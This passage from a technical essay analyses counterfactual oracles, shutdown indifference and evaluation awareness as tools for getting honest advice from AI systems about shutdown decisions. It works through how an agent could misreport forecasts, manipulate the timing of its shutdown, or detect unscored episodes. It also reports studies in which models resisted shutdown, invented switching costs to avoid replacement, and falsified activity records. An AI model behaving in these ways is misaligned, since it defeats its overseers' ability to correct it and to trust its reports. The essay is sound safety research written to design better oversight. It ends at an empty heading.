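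The overseers could set a standard by choosing a measure of how good an outcome is. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay an expert for recommendations under such a measure. Paying for the accuracy of the expert's forecast doesn't work. Suppose the best option is equally likely to lead to any of four outcomes, while a worse option is certain to lead to one bad outcome. Under a standard accuracy score, an honest forecast earns 0.25 on average for the best option and 1 for the worse one, so the expert recommends the worse one.

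Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the expert's payment must work like shares in the decision maker's project, which are worth more when the outcome is better. Shares can lead the expert to reveal the best option and the expected value of its outcome, but they can't reward honesty about anything else, such as the probability of a particular accident.

This solution doesn't transfer directly to a counterfactual oracle. Shares would give the oracle a stake in what happens after people read its advice. The decision maker in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model also follows the recommendation before paying for it, but nobody can follow a recommendation that an erasure has hidden. A machine could carry out the hidden recommendation, but then the answer would affect the world in a scored episode.

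A coin toss would avoid this problem. After an erasure, the coin decides whether to shut the system down, and the oracle's reward is the measured value of the outcome if its recommendation matches the coin, and zero otherwise. The recommendation can't influence the coin, so the oracle does best by recommending the option with the better expected outcome. The overseers would have to accept shutdowns by coin toss, with all the drawbacks of random decisions. They would also get advice only about the measure they had chosen. If they counted only accidents, the oracle would have no incentive to tell them they were ignoring something important.

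A human adviser could raise that objection, mention a consequence that nobody had asked about, or respond to a doubt with a further argument. A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for doing any of this. If the overseers ask how many hours of service will be lost in a shutdown, its highest-scoring answer is a number of hours, even if it has information that the same machines hold a hospital's only copy of its drug records.

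If the designers let the oracle add an explanation in its own words but scored only the number, the oracle would have no incentive to make the explanation true, and the explanation would have far more room than the number to influence readers. Rewarding the oracle for explanations that people find convincing would mean scoring answers that people had read, and would reward persuasion directly. It is safer to leave out the explanation and ask the oracle more questions, rewarding it with the sum of its scores on the answers. However, the overseers would then learn only about the considerations they had thought to ask about.

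This loss matters because people can judge some arguments, such as proofs, on their merits, whatever the motive behind them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design justifies the loss only if readers can't reliably tell a sound argument from a manipulative one. They make that pessimistic assumption about an arbitrarily intelligent oracle. If the system is weaker, or people can check each step of the argument, overseers might reasonably prefer to hear it.

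### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, has even less room to make an argument, because it can only pick from a short list. Its reward depends on what happens after people read its choice. The designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and put only shorter ones on the list. Because this design needs no erasures, overseers might use it alongside a counterfactual oracle to get a quick recommendation of "shut down" or "leave on".

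The short list offers limited protection here, because Armstrong and O'Rourke count an answer as safe if it won't lead to the oracle's release. Neither "shut down" nor "leave on" is likely to release the oracle, but either could be a disastrous decision about another system.

The oracle's questions should also be top answer preserving. Armstrong and O'Rourke test this by asking which answer would score best if the oracle had left its answer blank, and whether publishing an answer changes that. Asking the oracle to predict the overseers' decision can fail this test. Suppose they would leave the system on if they received a blank answer, but would otherwise do whatever the oracle predicted. If they receive a blank, "leave on" is the only correct prediction. If they read a prediction, it comes true whether it is "leave on" or "shut down", so the oracle can choose either one and be correct. Armstrong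 and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst for the design, because the oracle determines the outcome it is asked to predict.

Asking the oracle which choice would cause less harm, and basing its reward on the harm that follows, doesn't work either. If people saw only a blank answer, the harm would be the same whatever the oracle wrote, so every answer would get the same score. One answer could score better than another only if people acted on it. The oracle would then in effect be making the decision, and its reward would depend on the result.

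More practical questions can also fail. Suppose the overseers have already decided on a shutdown and ask which service will fail first. If staff know in advance, they can protect the payment system and the records, but not the telephones.

| Service | Chance of failing first without a warning | Chance of failing first if the oracle names it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 50% | 5% |
| Records | 30% | 10% |
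| Telephones | 20% | 20% |

A low-bandwidth oracle that earns a point for being right does best by naming the telephones, because theirs is the only failure that nobody can prevent. Without a warning, though, the telephones are the least likely to fail first. A counterfactual oracle would name payments, where a warning does the most good, but to score it, the overseers would have to go ahead with the shutdown after an erasure.

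The low-bandwidth oracle works better for facts that are already fixed. Suppose the inspectors know that one of five components is defective. The oracle's answer can't change which component is defective, so the best answer is the same whether or not anybody reads it. The inspectors can open the component it names and see at once whether it was right. The overseers get evidence about the system but still have to decide what to do with it.

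Overseers can't safely get a more detailed answer by splitting a question between several low-bandwidth oracles and scoring the answers together. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of two oracles that can each choose among 32 answers, which allows 1,024 combined messages. If nobody can score one answer until the other arrives, the oracles might produce a dangerous message that neither could have sent alone. The overseers must therefore check and reward each answer before they ask for the next. This is quick when they only have to open a component, but waiting for the consequences of a shutdown could take months, and by then they will already have made the decision they wanted help with.

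## Can the AI that faces shutdown be the one that answers?

The AI facing shutdown often has the most relevant information, such as which jobs it has half finished and which records only it can find. But it may also prefer one decision to the other. The earlier shutdown examples avoided this problem by assuming a separate oracle that gained nothing from either decision.

The incentive proof assumes that the oracle cares only about its score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove a general version in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. If an agent gets a fixed reward whenever some event happens, and can't change the event's probability, it behaves as if the event were impossible. For a counterfactual oracle, the event is people reading its answer. But an agent that also wants to finish a project or keep running doesn't get a fixed total reward when people read its answer, because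 it does better if they then decide to leave it on.

### When a false report pays

A short calculation, which does not come from the literature, shows how large this problem is. Let ε be the erasure rate and V the value the agent places on staying on, in the same units as its score. Compared with an honest answer, a false one lowers its expected score in an erased episode by L and raises its chance of staying on in a read episode by Δq. In erased episodes the answer can't affect the overseers' decision, so survival there adds the same amount to both options. The agent does better by misreporting when

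(1 − ε) · Δq · V > ε · L

Suppose the erasure rate is 5%, the false answer raises the chance of staying on by 30 percentage points, V is 10 and L is 1. The left side is 0.95 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.85 and the right side is 0.05, so the expected gain from lying is 57 times the expected loss. Honesty remains the best policy only if V is at most 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.3), or about 0.18, which means the agent must value staying on at less than about a fifth of the score it loses by lying.

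| Erasure rate | Largest V at which honesty is still best |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 3.3 |
| 75% | 10 |

To keep an agent with V = 10 honest, the operators would have to erase at least three in four answers. They could instead multiply the score by 57 or more, but they would need to know V to choose the multiple. V can also be negative, which means the agent expects to do better switched off. Such an agent would lie to bring about its own shutdown, and the same condition applies with the signs reversed.

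An agent that would obey a shutdown order might still try to prevent the order from being given. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, distinguishes shutting down on request from not trying to prevent the request. He writes that his dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A dog like that might still turn its head away so that nobody notices. When overseers ask an agent about its shutdown, they haven't yet given the order, and the agent's answer may determine whether they do.

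### Adding indifference

Counterfactual scoring rewards accuracy but can't cancel a stake that comes from somewhere else. Shutdown indifference sets V to zero, though on its own it gives the agent no reason to report truly. When the two are combined, the left side of the condition is zero, so any erasure rate above zero gives the agent a strict reason to be accurate.

The indifference doesn't have to be perfect if the agent is choosing between two fixed answers, such as yes and no. In the example above, any V up to 0.18 leaves the honest answer best. Numbers are less forgiving, because the agent can shade them. Suppose it forecasts the risk of an outage after a shutdown, and every percentage point it adds to the forecast raises its chance of staying on by one point. With squared error, its best exaggeration is

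(1 − ε) · V / 2ε

which at a 5% erasure rate is 9.5 times V. A V of 0.01 therefore adds 9.5 points to the forecast, and a V of 0.001 adds about one. As with the published forecasts in Chan's model, even a slight motive produces some distortion. But the distortion shrinks in proportion to V, so overseers who can bound the stake can also bound the error.

### Paying an agent for being switched off

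The standard way to build indifference is to compensate the agent for whatever it would lose. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. An AI with harmful plans would have to deal with the guard first, but if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so. The designers can arrange this without understanding what the AI wants. For each possible history up to the moment of the detonation, they subtract the utility the AI would expect if the explosives went off and add the utility it would expect if they didn't.

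Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. The agent acts, observes whether its programmers press the button, and acts again. It has one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down properly, U_S. If the programmers press the button, the agent gets U_S plus a payment that depends on its first action, a:

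f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

An agent that expects 10 units from running and 2 from shutting down gets 8 more if it shuts down. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so it won't give up even a fraction of a unit to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed.

Soares and colleagues also show that if the programmers set a fixed compensation too low, the agent will accept a loss to prevent the button press, and if they set it too high, the agent will accept a loss to cause one. In the first case, the agent manipulates when the change in probability times the value at stake exceeds the loss from manipulating times the chance of incurring it, which has the same form as the misreporting condition. They add that roughly correct compensation may be enough when manipulation carries a large loss. A counterfactual score is one way to attach such a loss to false reports.

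The score and the payment can interfere with each other, however. The formula subtracts everything the agent expects to receive after a press, given its action. Suppose that includes an accuracy score for its forecast of what a shutdown would do. If a careful forecast raises the expected score from 0.3 to 0.8, the payment falls by 0.5, and the agent gains nothing from the extra care. Designers who combine the two methods would have to calculate the payment without the score and add the score afterwards. (This follows from the formula, but Soares and colleagues don't discuss accuracy scores.)

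### Where the payments fail

Soares and colleagues don't regard the payments as a solution. One fault is that they give the agent an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose an agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 if there is no press. The payment gives it the same amount if there is a press, so it builds the arm to get 10 either way.

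An agent can use its answer to influence when it is shut down. Suppose its project is equally likely to succeed, which it values at 10, or to fail, which it values at 0. The result is due next month, and the overseers would otherwise toss a coin to decide whether to shut the agent down. A misleading answer might persuade them to wait for the result and shut it down only if the project fails. At an erasure rate of 5%, that raises the agent's expected utility by about 4.75, far more than the 0.05 it loses in expected score. The overall probability of a shutdown doesn't affect the agent's expected utility, but the circumstances that lead to one can affect it greatly. Armstrong's original version recommends a physically random trigger, such as a quantum measurement, partly so that the probability stays constant. A decision that overseers make after reading the agent's own report can't meet that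 requirement.

Another fault concerns the systems an agent creates. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because the balancing compensates it for any loss that follows. A counterfactual score could give the agent a reason to answer accurately when overseers ask which machines would keep running, provided a scorer could check, but it would still have no reason to fix them. Soares and colleagues think the incentive to manage the news might be fixable, but that this fault is harder to fix because it follows from the balancing itself.

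The agent may also delete its corrective payment. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that doing so would not change its expected reward, so it has no reason to leave the payment in place. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full amount, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the payment. But the agent then has a small stake in the outcome, which the accuracy score would have to outweigh.

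Timing also causes problems. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the payment equals whatever the agent expects once it reaches the point where people can press the button, and finds that the agent may still try to avoid reaching that point. An agent whose payment depends on its prospects on the day of the overseers' meeting could likewise have a reason to prevent the meeting.

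### A score that outlasts the system

When overseers shut the agent down in an erased episode, it is already off by the time the scorer can judge its forecast. If only a running system can receive a score, the agent is never rewarded for forecasting a shutdown's consequences. It would therefore have a reason to be accurate only about what happens if it stays on.

Such a rule also gives any agent that values its later scores a new reason to survive. Suppose the agent expects 40 more questions and earns an average of one unit for each scored answer. At a 5% erasure rate, those future scores are worth 2 units, so V is 2 even if the agent wants only good scores. That is more than ten times the limit of 0.18.

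Raising the erasure rate hardly helps, because it also raises the value of surviving. With N future questions worth s each when scored, V equals N·ε·s. The ε cancels from the misreporting condition except in one place, and a false report pays when

(1 − ε) · Δq · N · s > L

In the example, the left side is 11.4 and the right side is 1. The operators would have to erase about 92% of answers to make honesty the agent's best strategy. Larger scores don't help, since they increase both sides equally. Plain squared error reverses the incentive, so an agent that minded future penalties would welcome a shutdown.

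The score therefore has to count whether or not the agent is still running. This is easy to specify for an agent with an explicit utility function, which can depend on the number the scorer eventually records. It is harder for a trained network, because a score only has an effect by changing the network. Developers could store a copy of the network and update it with scores that arrive after the shutdown, so that training would include forecasts about shutdowns that really happened. They would still have to find out whether the network had learned to care about accuracy after its own shutdown.

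### What tests of current models have found

Nobody has measured V for a current model in units that could go into the misreporting condition. The best-known experiments test whether models will block a shutdown. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models solved a series of maths problems and ran a script to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next request would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. After an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 resisted in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction outranked every other one cut its rate to 2%.

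Thorstad also reports a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind. Three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions explained that they could comply by continuing to request problems. They also stopped when told they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. An agent that placed a high value on its own survival should have resisted more after hearing that. The results fit better with models trying to finish an assigned task under unclear instructions.

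A study of advice is closer to the overseers' problem. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 invented decisions about replacing one AI system with another that scored up to 5 percentage points better on average. Each model considered every case twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often it favoured the system whose role it was playing both times. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models.

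In the first role, models often invented switching costs and operational risks that they dismissed as negligible in the second. Overseers would ask about exactly these consequences. A longer chain of reasoning reduced the bias, from 76.6% in one version of a Qwen model to 33.2% in its reasoning version. But telling the reasoning version that it was being evaluated cut its rate further, to 19.7%, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving differently when they recognise a test.

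Even a high rate doesn't establish a desire to survive, because the models were playing assigned roles in an invented decision, and a model may argue for whichever side it is told to represent. A low rate can also mislead. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores. Overseers who relied on its answers might shut down a system they should have kept.

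*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much a model values survival. The researchers offered eight models a choice of 1, 2 or 3 points and attached a penalty to the 3, such as a shutdown with a severity from 0 to 10. A model that picks 2 gives up a point to avoid the penalty. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched away from 3 at a severity of about 0.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 3, while the estimate for GPT-5 was above 12, beyond the end of the scale. However, the choices were mostly too erratic to support a measurement of V. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence met the researchers' standard for coherent trade-offs, and none of the five involved shutdown. The points also existed only in the prompt, so they can't be compared with a score that a model was trained to earn.

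*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two other studies of self-preservation and rates their evidence as weak but positive. One put 16 models in emergencies where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal, so it may have tested problem-solving more than self-preservation. A slightly exaggerated forecast would be a subtle form of self-preservation, and according to the review, neither study looked for subtle or strategic forms.

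Subtle shutdown resistance is hard to recognise from the text of an answer. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model to argue against its own replacement by citing lost context and unfinished work. It also describes versions of the training answers that left out any personal stake but still recommended keeping the model for the same operational reasons. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses a grading guide that counts transition risks and sunk costs as shutdown resistance when they serve to avoid a shutdown. The grader has to infer why an objection was raised, and some transition risks are real. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would be a better test, because a biased forecaster would overstate the harm of its own shutdown more than the harm of shutting down a similar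 system.

### Asking a different system

If overseers can't show that an agent's stake is small enough, they can put the question to a separate oracle. Migliarini and colleagues provide some evidence that this helps. They also had models judge the same cases as outsiders. When models played the proposed replacement, their verdicts consistently matched the outsider verdicts. When the most biased models played the system in use, their verdicts matched the outsider verdicts only weakly or tended to contradict them.

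The drawback is that the separate oracle has less information than the agent. Suppose a shutdown causes 10 units of harm in 20% of cases and 1 unit in the rest, while leaving the agent on causes 4 units in every case. The agent has the information to tell which case applies, but the oracle has only the average harm of a shutdown, 2.8 units.

| Source the overseers rely on | What they do | Expected harm |
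|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | Shut it down only when the harm would be 1 | 1.6 |
| Separate oracle | Always shut it down | 2.8 |
| Agent that always claims the harm would be 10 | Always leave it on | 4.0 |

If the overseers can't tell an honest agent from a lying one, they should prefer the agent's answer only if they think the agent is honest more than half the time. Giving the oracle better records would narrow the gap between 2.8 and 1.6 without relying on the agent's motives.

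But those records may come from the agent itself. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Some developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they ran, and about 7% of the agents examined tried this on a small scale. An oracle that relied on such a record would repeat the agent's false account even with no motive to deceive. Lu and Bengio recommend monitoring that copies an agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, so that the agent can't edit the copy.

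A separate system may also have preferences. In the tests with real benchmark results, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials. It accepted replacement by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although the Claude model had the stronger results. An oracle from the same family as the agent might likewise favour the agent. Lu and Bengio mention cases of "peer preservation", in which models break safety rules to protect other AI systems, but give no figures for how often this happens.

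LawZero's Predictor is meant to have no preferences of either kind. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety claim to harm from hidden goals, and exclude mistakes caused by too little data. An outside predictor without access to the agent's information can be expected to make such mistakes.

Overseers can still use the agent's knowledge. The Predictor's training records separate claims from facts, so a company's statement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company said so. The agent's account of its own shutdown could be recorded the same way. If the agent claims that a payment system will fail without it, the oracle can estimate how likely that is, given who made the claim, and staff can test the system. This works best for claims that people can check before they decide. If a claim depends on something only the agent has seen, the oracle can do little more than judge how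 reliable the agent has been.

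## Will a trained system behave the same way when its answer is read?

A counterfactual oracle learns only from erased episodes, in which nobody reads its answer, but it is useful only in episodes where people do read the answer. The design therefore depends on the oracle behaving the same way in both kinds of episode. That can fail if the oracle can tell which kind it is in, or if training has given it some goal other than a high score in the current episode.

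### Clues about the draw

Christiano's guarantee in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* holds only while the learner can't predict which cases the random draw will pick. If it can predict them perfectly, training constrains only the answers that a machine will score, not the ones that people will read.

Even an imperfect clue weakens the guarantee. Suppose the erasure rate is 5%, and some feature of the question, such as the hour when it arrives, is present in 90% of erased episodes and 10% of read ones. Out of 10,000 questions, the numbers would be as follows. (This example is invented and does not come from the literature.)

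| | Erased episodes | Read episodes | Chance of being scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Cue absent | 50 | 8,550 | 0.6% |

When the cue is absent, the chance that an answer will be scored falls from 5% to about 0.6%, and 90% of the answers people read are given without the cue. An oracle that is trying only to maximize its score should still answer these questions accurately, because any answer might be scored. But it would have only 50 training examples without the cue, and people would read 8,550 of the answers it gives without it.

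The cue also makes honesty much more fragile in an agent with another motive. In the earlier shutdown example, with a 5% erasure rate, honesty was the best policy for any stake up to 0.18. When the agent can check for the cue, that limit falls to 0.02 in episodes where the cue is absent and rises to 1.6 where it is present. An agent with a stake of 0.1 would be honest if no such cue existed. With the cue available, it lies whenever the cue is absent, which happens in 90% of the episodes that people read but only 10% of those that the machine scores. Its scored answers therefore make it look much more honest than it is with readers.

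If the draw is made after the answer, from a physically random source, the question contains no clue to the result. Clues are more likely to come from how operators set up and use the draw. An ordinary pseudorandom generator computes each number from an internal state, so a system that worked out the state could predict the draws. A more common risk is that operators will exempt some questions. Withholding an urgent answer can do harm, so they may turn erasures off in emergencies. They would want to exempt a question about shutting down a dangerous system, for example. If the oracle recognises an emergency, its answer then has no chance of being scored, so it has no incentive to be accurate.

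Training the oracle first on settled questions requires fewer erasures, but it creates a similar clue. If machines score all the questions about last year and hardly any about next year, the oracle can make a good guess from the date alone about whether its answer will be read.

### How well models recognise a test

The closest experiments test whether language models can tell evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 recorded conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

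Li and colleagues then calculated each model's AUROC, the chance that it would score a randomly chosen evaluation higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones. The invented cue above would have an AUROC of 0.90, so it is about as informative as the best model's judgment of a whole transcript.

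Some of this success may come from quirks of the data. Which model wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, although it has nothing to do with whether the session was a test. Every judge rated sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The real-use records also came from public collections, which may not resemble the traffic a company sees.

The benchmark measures what models can recognise when asked, which may differ from what they notice unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it, since models that answer without writing out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time.

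Researchers can also look for the distinction inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of six models. In all six, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. According to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), models detect evaluations better as they get larger, and the improvement follows a regular mathematical curve.

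These figures don't estimate how well an oracle could predict an erasure, because models recognise tests by how they differ from real use. If the draw comes after the answer and applies to every question, the erased questions are a random sample of all the questions, and even the most capable judge should score 0.5. But the experiments do show that if operators let the erased questions become different from the ones people read, a capable model could probably notice, including when the difference is between settled questions and live ones.

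### Recognising training from the inside

A model might also detect training even if the question gives no clue. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network's internal activity to keep it from relying on any one part. Developers turn dropout off when people use the model, so a network that could sense it would have evidence that it was in training.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters at LawZero. They showed each model two sentences, disturbed its internal activity with dropout or random noise while it processed one of them, and asked it which sentence that was. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%.

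The disturbance might have drawn the models toward one sentence, whatever the question. To check, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked something unrelated, such as which sentence was about animals. The models answered almost perfectly at strengths where they could also locate the disturbance.

Naming the disturbance was much harder. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, got steadily better at telling dropout from noise as the disturbance got stronger. Neither showed this pattern with any of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", so they seem to connect what happens inside them with what the words mean. According to their developers' documents, the models were never trained with either disturbance.

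Dropout may seem irrelevant to an oracle whose answer exists before the draw. But it could enter through the training step. To learn from an erased episode, a training program usually runs the network on the question again and adjusts it according to the error in the new output. If dropout is on during this second run, the network produces its scored output under conditions that never occur when people read an answer. Developers could avoid this by using the same settings for both runs, or by leaving dropout out altogether, as many recent language models do. (This application to oracles is not in the LawZero paper.)

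The experiment shows that models can detect such a signal, but not that any model treats it as evidence of training or changes its behaviour because of it. However, Fornasiere and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 reports that its recent models can distinguish training from deployment, and that early in reinforcement learning most long coding episodes are "grader aware".

An oracle would not become dishonest just because it could tell when its answer would be read. If it has learned to forecast accurately when it expects to be scored, it may well do the same when it doesn't, because nothing has taught it otherwise. The ability to tell the difference becomes dangerous when the system also has a goal it could advance by giving a different answer.

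### Goals that look the same in training

Training may not produce a system that tries to minimise only its error in the current episode, which Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists as an unsolved problem. Researchers call this a problem of inner alignment, meaning the goal a system learns may differ from the goal its training rewards. The post's 2019 comments contain one of the most detailed discussions of how this could happen to an oracle.

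The AI safety researcher Alex Turner questioned Dai's assumption that the oracle can't influence its own score. He pointed out that a physical machine computes the score, and a capable system could interfere with it. Dai asked whether this was still a serious risk if the answer stayed in storage and the machine only measured the distance between two numbers. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network, would not optimise for such interference, and that the concern was a matter of inner alignment.

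Dai then applied this to two possible systems, one that aims for a low recorded error and one that aims for an answer close to the truth. Unless the first gets an opportunity to tamper, both give the same answers and receive the same scores, so training can't favour either. He soon noticed that aiming for an answer close to the truth isn't safe either, since a system could achieve it by changing the truth. The table also includes a longer-range goal that came up later in the discussion.

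| What the system wants | What it might do if it got the chance |
|---|---|
| A low recorded error | Change the record |
| An answer close to the outcome | Change the outcome |
| A low error across many episodes | Influence readers so that later questions are easier |
| An answer close to the outcome, ignoring its own influence on the outcome | Nothing except forecast |

The designers want only the last system, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". He was unsure whether training could produce it.

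How much this matters depends on whether trained networks have goals in this sense. A forecaster that has learned many patterns about company profits may not be trying to achieve anything. Turner's objection applies to systems that search for ways to reach an objective, and participants in the discussion assumed that a sufficiently capable oracle might be such a system.

### Whether training rewards looking ahead

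A goal that extends past the current episode is the most serious threat to the design. A commenter named Ofer described a training method that would encourage such a goal even though it uses only the result of the current episode. The method replaces all the model's parameters with random ones if the model fails in an episode, and leaves them unchanged if it succeeds.

An invented example shows why this favours longer-range behaviour. Suppose one kind of model answers each question on its merits and fails 10% of the time. Another words its answers so that readers ask easier questions in future, and fails 1% of the time. The first kind lasts 10 episodes on average before the method replaces it, and the second lasts 100. If each random replacement is equally likely to be either kind, the manipulative kind will be in place about 91% of the time.

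Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates after each question how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error on that question. It treats the question as fixed, so it doesn't reward a parameter for having brought about an easy question. Dai argued that it would therefore lead away from any model that makes a larger error now in order to make smaller ones later. Ofer agreed and withdrew the argument as it applied to gradient descent, but thought it still applied to evolutionary methods, which keep the models that survive.

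Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, called the problem "non-myopia" and distinguished two ways it could arise. In population-based training, developers train several versions of a model side by side and replace the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. If they compare performance over many episodes, they directly reward a model that improves its own future. Ordinary gradient descent provides no such reward, but Hubinger still found non-myopia quite plausible there, because models with long-range goals might be simpler or easier to find through training.

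Dai doubted this. He reasoned that a far-sighted network would probably have parameters that control how far ahead it plans, and that gradient descent would adjust them until it planned no further than the current episode. Hubinger replied that reinforcement learning agents learn to value later rewards within an episode, and that they might naturally go on valuing rewards beyond it if the boundary between episodes is blurred, as it is in the real world. Dai answered that a supervised oracle gives only one answer per episode, so it has no later steps to value.

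Dai's argument is persuasive when the oracle can't predict erasures and looking ahead makes its answers less accurate. An answer shaped to influence next month's questions will usually be a slightly worse forecast, so it will score lower in erased episodes. But gradient descent won't discourage looking ahead when it doesn't lower the score. This could happen if the oracle can choose between two wordings that earn the same score, or if it can detect that nobody will score the answer. Unpredictable erasures therefore help to control which goals the oracle learns, as well as what it has an incentive to say.

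It is also hard to be sure that a training method is confined to one episode. Dai pointed out that Ofer's method appears to consider only the current episode, and said he had to simulate it mentally to see the problem. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether the method would be more likely to produce a model with some property, such as acting to secure high rewards later. He said that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly.

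That question should cover everything developers do, including between training runs. Suppose a company trains ten oracles by gradient descent, offers them to customers, and keeps the one they use most. Keeping the most-used oracle is a form of population-based selection, and it rewards influence over readers. LawZero's consequence-invariant training rules out this kind of selection.

Even if training produces an oracle that cares only about the current episode, that may not be enough. Ofer imagined such an oracle being unable to tell which of several running copies it is. It might try to have many more copies run in conditions where success is certain, so that it is more likely to be one of them. Another participant replied that training would penalise this if it happened during training, which makes it another inner alignment problem.

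### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that training LawZero's Predictor is extremely unlikely to produce a system capable of causing serious harm, whether from a hidden goal or an ordinary error. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, even with a safety check that withholds risky answers. They do not try to prove that the Predictor can't acquire a hidden goal.

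They sort predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from those of an ideal honest forecaster. Within each band, some share of randomly initialised predictors is dangerous. Let R be the largest such share in any band, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases the share in any band. Then at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

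The predictor's chance of being dangerous is at most C × R in every band, so its overall chance is also at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the overall chance would be at most 1 in 10,000.

The argument that R is small relies on the harm requiring many coordinated mistakes. In Bengio and colleagues' example, the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to many users who were healthy at the start. To cause that harm, the Predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

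Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. If they aren't, R could be far larger. A network uses the same parameters for every question, so a single bad rule, such as treating gradual changes in a user's mood as harmless, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in 1,000 followed that rule, the dangerous share would be about one in 1,000, no matter how many mistakes the harm required. A hidden goal could also produce coordinated mistakes.

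C is just as hard to determine. Consequence-invariant training removes any signal that directly favours predictors for their effects on the world, so there is no obvious reason for it to favour dangerous ones. It could still do so by accident, if the features that make a predictor accurate also make it more likely to be dangerous. The theorem assumes a limit on this effect rather than deriving one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally established that R is small for any specific scenario. They also have to assume separately that even the ideal forecaster would be safe behind the check, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to harm.

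The argument leaves open whether a system might behave well only in training. A predictor that made its dangerous mistakes only on questions it recognised as real would have a low training loss, because few of those mistakes would count towards it. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions at least a minimum total weight, but this doesn't ensure that training covers every question that will matter. They must therefore rely on such predictors being rare, even among predictors with low losses.

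Part of this argument could also apply to a counterfactual oracle, since it too receives no training signal from answers that people read. But the Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, whereas an oracle that keeps learning during use is later trained on examples from a world that its earlier answers helped shape. Gradient descent does not reward the oracle for shaping that world, but choosing between versions of the oracle might.

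The argument is also weakest for the question overseers would ask. It applies to harms that require many coordinated mistakes, but a single false forecast might be enough to keep a dangerous system running. In the chatbot example, 1% of predictors make any given mistake, which is too many when one answer decides whether the system keeps running.

### Tests that could tell the cases apart

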